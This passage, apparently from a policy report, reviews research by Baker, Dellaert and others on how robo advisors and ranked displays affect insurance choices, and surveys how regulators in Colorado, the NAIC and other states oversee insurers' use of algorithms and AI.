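In all of this work, the help pointed toward the right plan. *Partitioning Sorted Sets* (Dellaert, Baker and Johnson 2017) also tested what happens when it doesn't. The researchers asked 1,577 members of a Dutch online panel to choose among ten health plans for someone else, using a rule that made one plan the best buy. Some participants saw all ten plans at once, while others saw the top three and had to click to see the rest. The researchers also varied whether the plans were sorted nearly perfectly, slightly wrongly or close to randomly. In the close-to-random order, the best plan was fifth, outside the top three.

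The short list helped people when the order was good or only slightly wrong, but hurt them when the order was close to random. When the order was close to random, only 11 percent of people with a short list clicked to see more plans, compared with 9 percent when the order was good. They apparently could not tell that the best plan was missing.

A second experiment drew 846 responses from Americans, who chose among eight plans and earned more for better choices. Dellaert, Johnson and Baker (2019) reanalyzed both experiments in *Choice Architecture for Healthier Insurance Choices* and reported the costs of each design in the American one. Some designs used a short list, which showed three plans and a button for the rest. People overpaid by about $865 with the worst design, a short list that left out the best plan. A good order without a short list cut this to about $295, and the best design,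 which combined a good order with a short list, cut it to about $122.

Both papers also include sales data from the Dutch comparison site Independer, on whose supervisory board Dellaert had sat. After the site began ranking plans by price and quality instead of price alone, and showing only three at first, the share of buyers who chose the top plan rose from 47.6 to 60.8 percent. But the site ran a large advertising campaign at the same time, which probably brought in different customers, and the researchers could not tell whether the top plan was the best one for each buyer. The figures are therefore better evidence that design influences which plans people buy than that it helps them choose better ones.

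Dellaert, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Architecture for Healthier Insurance Decisions*, then tested a mostly reversed ranking, as might happen if a firm put its most profitable plans first. The 1,646 American participants chose among eight plans. With the bad ranking, a short list raised the average overpayment from $571 to $912. With a good ranking, the short list seemed to lower it from $526 to $410, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

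Another experiment in the same article shows that a site can cost people money without favoring any insurer. Most state marketplaces listed plans by premium, ten to a page. Among 946 participants choosing from forty plans, those who saw this layout overpaid by about $2,700, compared with about $800 for those who first saw three plans ranked by a rough prediction of total spending. Ranking by premium is easy to explain and involves no deception, so a regulator who checked only for honesty would pass it.

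Together these experiments strongly support inspecting the ranking and the display together. They support auditing less directly, because they tested people's choices and not regulators' ability to find a bad design. The researchers also gave participants a precise goal and knew which plan was best, whereas a regulator has to judge advice for people whose future care and preferences are uncertain. Dellaert and colleagues suggest that firms could store the options, the layout and the customer's choice so that someone could check the advice later, but they note that researchers still need to study how well such measures work.

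### Would disclosure be enough?

This inspection takes staff and expertise, and a regulator might prefer to make firms reveal their commissions and let customers decide. Securities law already relies heavily on such disclosure. In 2017 guidance, the Securities and Exchange Commission required investment robo advisors to describe their conflicts of interest specifically enough for clients to understand them.

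Baker and Dellaert "question whether mere disclosure should be adequate" in a footnote about a lawsuit alleging that two companies had designed a robo advisor to steer users into high-fee investments. They don't develop the point there, but their account of why regulators supervise intermediaries gives a reason for it. People go to an advisor because they can't evaluate the products themselves, so they can't judge the advisor by the quality of its recommendations either.

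In the hypothetical audit, a notice might tell the light user that the site earns $500 on Plan A and $100 on Plan B. The user would have reason to be suspicious, but would not know that Plan A costs $1,800 more, or whether the commission had changed the ranking, without doing the calculation they came to the site to avoid.

The 2022 experiment with the upside-down ranking offers some indirect evidence. The site warned all participants that its ranking might not be fully accurate, and the short list still made the bad ranking more expensive. But that warning was vague. A blunt statement that the site earns five times as much on the first plan might have more effect, though none of these experiments tested one.

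## What should regulators do as algorithms spread, and what have they done?

Baker and Dellaert describe inspections that cover one advisor at a time. They also argue that regulators need to look at the market as a whole, because software that serves each customer well can still do damage once most buyers rely on it.

### Why scale changes the problem

Baker and Dellaert say the harm from bad advice depends on how many people it reaches, how likely it is and how much it costs each of them. They expect all three to grow as robo advisors gain market share. A program can reach far more people than a human agent can, and a mistake may cost each customer more because the program may advise on more of a household's finances.

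They compare hotel concierges with Google and Yelp. Concierges who give bad restaurant advice make different mistakes, but a systematic error on a website misleads everyone in the same way. If an error in the software behind an exchange as large as Aon Hewitt's made 300,000 people overpay by $200 each, it would cost them $60 million in total. The same error by a human agent with 300 customers would cost them $60,000, and another agent would probably make a different error.

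Competition between firms reduces this danger only if their models differ. Baker and Dellaert warn that if the models are too similar, customers' losses could be correlated closely enough to threaten the financial system.

Another danger is advice that is sensible for each buyer but bad for buyers as a group. A learning algorithm must sometimes try an option that doesn't look best on current information, but each customer would rather get the one that looks best. Baker and Dellaert also give the example of the navigation app Waze, which can slow traffic as a whole if it gives every driver the fastest available route, because drivers then compete for the same roads. Insurance is similar because what one person pays depends on who else is in the pool.

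They don't work through an insurance case, but the invented pool, with eighty people who expect losses of $500 a year and twenty who expect $2,000, can be used as one. Suppose these people can choose between a full plan, which pays all their losses, and a half plan, which pays half. At first people choose badly, and each plan gets half of each group. The full plan breaks even at a premium of $800 and the half plan at $400. Including uninsured losses, a low-risk person can then expect to spend $800 in the full plan or $650 in the half plan, and a high-risk person $800 or $1,400.

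Now everyone gets an accurate advisor. It recommends the half plan to low-risk people and the full plan to high-risk people, the cheapest choice for each group at those prices. But the full plan now has only high-risk members, so its premium rises to $2,000, while the half plan's falls to $250. The next year, the advisor correctly tells the high-risk people to switch to the half plan, and the full plan closes. With everyone in the half plan, its premium returns to $400.

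Total expected costs are still $80,000, but the high-risk group now pays $6,000 more of them, and nobody can buy full cover. The example leaves out the value people place on avoiding a large bill, which would keep some of them in the full plan. Transfers between plans, like those under the Affordable Care Act, could also prevent the collapse. Baker and Dellaert called such risks "conceptual and speculative" in 2018 and thought that weak oversight had probably done little harm by then.

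### The cost of examining software

Regulators would need new staff to look for these problems. Baker and Dellaert argue that the benefits "almost certainly" exceed the costs, because one examination of a widely used program covers all its customers. If reviewing a human agent with 300 customers cost $2,000, reviewing the 1,000 agents who serve 300,000 people would cost $2 million. A regulator could spend $500,000 examining a single program that serves the same people and still save money.

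Those figures are invented, and Baker and Dellaert offer no estimates. The saving would also shrink if a vendor customized the program for each client or changed it every month, or if fifty state insurance departments each repeated the work. The argument is much stronger if the states share their findings, as Baker and Dellaert want them to.

### The regulatory trajectory

Baker and Dellaert thought there was too little research in 2018 to support a list of rules. They instead proposed a "regulatory trajectory" in which regulators first learn, then build expertise, and only then set rules that tighten as automation spreads.

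Baker and Dellaert suggest that regulators begin by gathering information about the market and working out what skills they themselves lack. They model this on the market review, a common early step for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. In its 2016 review of financial advice, the agency treated automation as a way to reach people without access to it, but did not address the problems Baker and Dellaert raise.

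The regulator would then hire or buy in the expertise it lacks, including data science, computer science, behavioral economics and psychology. It could build on the work of large financial firms that buy robo advice, which were already developing ways to check its quality.

It would choose a strategy only after that. Baker and Dellaert expect regulators to become stricter over time about competence, honesty and suitability, and to automate much of the checking.

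In the policy brief *Regulating Robo Advisors*, Baker and Dellaert (2017) urged regulators to start while the stakes were small. They thought some firms might welcome independent certification because it would make their advice more credible.

Because robo advisors had a small market share, Baker and Dellaert did not propose the precautionary principle, under which regulators restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. The case for learning before restricting therefore gets weaker as that share grows.

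### Prizes, records and product data

Regulation has its own risks. Baker and Dellaert worry that powerful established firms will press for weaker oversight and that the cost of compliance will keep new firms out. Designers may also learn what regulators like and build increasingly similar models, which would be more likely to fail together.

They propose to counter these dangers with "contests of contests." An agency would pay large cash prizes to organizations that invent good competitions for robo advisors. One competition might score health insurance advisors on how well they predict costs, and another on how well they serve people with rare diseases. Because the measures would vary and change, firms would have less reason to design their advisors for any single one.

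This is a good way to keep models from growing alike. It might also help new firms, which could win a contest without being well known. It does less to reduce industry pressure, since a firm that loses a contest can still lobby.

Baker and Dellaert suggest making advisors more accountable by keeping records like the "black boxes" proposed for self-driving cars. For every customer, a firm could store the information that went in, the algorithm, the screens, the market conditions and the outcome. If a buyer learned before an operation that the recommended plan excluded their surgeon, the record would show whether the buyer had named the surgeon and what data the software had about the plan's network. Baker and Dellaert leave open whether regulators have the legal power to demand such records, and they don't discuss the privacy risk of storing so much medical and financial detail.

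Baker and Dellaert's last proposal concerns complicated products. Sellers have long used these to exploit buyers, so consumer advocates have called for simple, "plain vanilla" products. Baker and Dellaert think good robo advisors could make product variety safer, so regulators might worry less about what products contain and more about the data behind the advice. Insurers would disclose product details electronically to robo advisors, and customers could easily authorize the release of their records. The advisors would give regulators the data needed to verify the advisors' competence and honesty.

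That would also deal with insurers that refuse to share product data. But it would work only if people use good advisors. Anyone who shopped without one would face a more complicated market with less protection.

### What has changed since 2018

Baker and Dellaert left the opacity of machine learning out of their analysis because, as they understood it, robo advisors made little use of the technique, though their footnotes mention Picwell as an exception. Their other reason was that other scholars were studying governments' use of machine learning, and financial regulators could "piggy back" on the results.

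Insurers now use such models widely. Claims Journal's *AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (2026), written by two lawyers, describes models that estimate the probability of loss for an individual risk, such as one house. It also cites surveys by the NAIC, the state regulators' association, which found that insurers widely use AI to estimate and sort home and car claims.

Opaque models make it harder for a regulator to get a useful explanation of how an algorithm works. Regulators can still run test customers through a model, because that requires only its results. But a model with hundreds of inputs has too many combinations to try them all, so testing could miss a serious fault.

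In 2018 Baker and Dellaert also found no insurance or banking regulator that had published guidance like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority's 2016 report on digital investment advice. They suggested that the NAIC or an active state department do similar work for online insurance brokers. The NAIC and several states have since issued guidance on AI, but mainly for insurers rather than independent comparison sites.

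### Colorado's law and the missing test

In 2021, Colorado passed a law that forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly by race, religion, sex, disability and several other traits. The ban extends to discrimination through outside data, algorithms and predictive models, according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021). The insurance commissioner must write rules for each type of insurance on how insurers can show that they have tested for such discrimination. Those rules must let insurers use data sources the state has already assessed and found acceptable. This provision resembles Baker and Dellaert's point about cost, because one assessment can serve many companies.

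The main rules are in the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025). They have applied to life insurers since November 2023 and to car and health insurers since October 2025. An insurer that uses outside data, such as credit scores or a driver's telematics data, must have:

- oversight by its board or a board committee
- an up-to-date inventory of its data sources and models, with version control and reasons for any material change
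- ongoing monitoring of how the models perform, including "drift," a change in performance over time
- a complaints process that tells people enough to act on a decision against them
- an annual report in which an officer attests to compliance, or a plan to correct any failure

The insurer remains responsible when a vendor supplies the data or the model. The regulation is narrower than the law in that it requires insurers to look for unfair discrimination only by race.

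It also refers to quantitative tests that the state will prescribe, but the state had not adopted any by mid-2026. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing such tests in their 2024 and 2025 reports and said the Division would expect a description after that. The Division reissued the bulletin in June 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the new version covers life, car and health insurers and excuses each group until the state adopts testing rules for it.

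Colorado therefore banned a result before deciding how to measure it, whereas Baker and Dellaert wanted regulators to build expertise before setting an agenda. The delay partly supports their approach but also shows a weakness in it, because insurers can keep using their models for years while regulators learn. Colorado can check that an insurer has procedures, but it has no prescribed test of whether the resulting premiums unfairly disadvantage a racial group.

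UConn Law's provisional program for the 2025 conference on AI and insurance law lists both Baker and Jason Lapham of Colorado's insurance division, but that is not evidence that Baker influenced Colorado's rules.

### The NAIC's bulletin and pilot

In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. According to an NAIC issue brief, the bulletin clarifies that existing insurance laws apply to AI and sets out what regulators expect on governance, documentation, testing and outside vendors. It creates no new law. By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it, according to an NAIC list (2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own rules or guidance.

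Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written AI program that covers matters such as notice to consumers, internal controls and vendors, according to Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin*. Regulators may ask for documents about the program during an investigation. Baker and Dellaert likewise wanted regulators to work under their existing legal authority where possible. But a well-documented program can still contain a bad model, so regulators also need the skill to judge what they receive.

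The NAIC has been developing a set of questions for examining insurers' use of AI, first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* describes a draft in which one part measures how much an insurer uses AI and another assesses how it governs that use. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that regulators also want to know about training data, change histories and whether the company can explain a result.

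Twelve states began a pilot in March 2026. NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) says they were using the questions in financial and conduct examinations of insurers and in more general inquiries. The pilot was due to run through September, and that month the NAIC expanded it to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. The NAIC planned two rounds of public comment and hoped to adopt a final version at its fall meeting.

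Of these measures, the pilot is closest to Baker and Dellaert's trajectory. In February minutes published by the NAIC (2026), Commissioner Houdek explained that the states would keep the scope broad to collect as much information as possible, then narrow it based on feedback. The participating states have also shared what they have learned. But the pilot's questions rely heavily on insurers' self-reporting, while Baker and Dellaert also wanted regulators to try difficult test cases.

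The pilot has met the industry pressure they predicted. Hilton (2025), in *NAIC’s 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, reported heavy criticism from trade groups. The February minutes also mention proposed wording clarifying that parts of the governance assessment were not meant to create new requirements. The criticism did not stop the pilot, but it could still affect the final version.

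Many insurers get their data and models from the same outside companies. In late 2025 an NAIC working group released a draft framework under which those companies would register with state insurance departments, as Willkie's *NAIC Report* (2025) describes. Registration could address the risk that one faulty model causes errors at many insurers at once, and could let regulators examine a shared model once instead of at every insurer. Baker and Dellaert had earlier asked, in a slide presentation, whether robo-advice software should need a license.

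The NAIC has also considered going beyond a bulletin to a model law on AI, which would be binding in states that passed it. It asked for views on the idea in May 2025, according to Mondaq's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*.

### Automated claims decisions

The same slides, Baker and Dellaert's *Regulatory Challenges for Robo-Advice*, extend the idea of a robo advisor to claims. They describe one type as an interface between a financial company and its customers, which may handle purchases, service or claims. Their examples are two chatbots used by the insurer Lemonade. Maya sells policies and Jim takes claims.

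The slides contain nothing more about claims, and their questions for regulators are about advice. Some of those questions, such as what a model is designed to maximize, also apply easily to claims. But the company that uses a claims program also has to pay the claims, so the conflict of interest is more direct than the one created by a broker's commission.

Automation can also help claimants by speeding up estimates and document review. Car insurance claims take an average of 22.3 days to resolve, according to a J.D. Power study that Claims Journal cites.

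The current lawsuits over claims tools may depend on what can be learned about an insurer's software from its records. In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, lawyers at Cohen Ziffer advise policyholders to seek the data that insurers used to train their AI. They argue that software built to optimize payouts could support a claim of bad faith (failing to deal honestly or reasonably with a customer), and that the limits an insurer sets on its use of AI may also conflict with its duty of good faith.

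Suppose two insurers each use a model that recommends $6,000 for a damaged roof. One trained its model on what similar repairs cost, and the other on the lowest offers that past claimants had accepted. The second insurer would have much more trouble defending its recommendation, and the training data would reveal the difference between the two models.

Resolving a dispute over human review requires records of the individual claim. If an employee approved the model's recommendation, the claimant would want to know what the employee saw, how long they spent on it and how often they overruled the model. Baker and Dellaert's black box would hold much of this information if an insurer applied it to claims. Colorado's inventory would help identify which version of the model was used, but the regulation doesn't expressly require a full record of each decision.

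In Colorado, when a health insurer uses outside data, or models that rely on it, to help decide whether to deny or change a request for care, a health care provider acting for the insurer must be ultimately responsible for the decision. Connecticut has proposed going further on testing. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported in December that insurers there would also need a way to halt unauthorized actions by AI.

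### Other consumer markets

Baker and Dellaert call automated financial advice a "good case study" for other consumer markets that are being automated. Financial regulators already have legal authority, long experience and many tools, so they are well placed to experiment. Sellers of other complicated goods and services have similar opportunities to exploit buyers, and techniques that protect insurance buyers might protect buyers in those markets too.

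They add that not everything will carry over to automated advice about cars, homes or vacations, but they don't say which parts won't. Their restaurant example suggests one limit, because they doubt regulators need to supervise advice about where to eat when bad advice does so little harm, even on a large scale. Pooling probably won't carry over either, since a traveler's hotel bill doesn't depend on the other guests' health.
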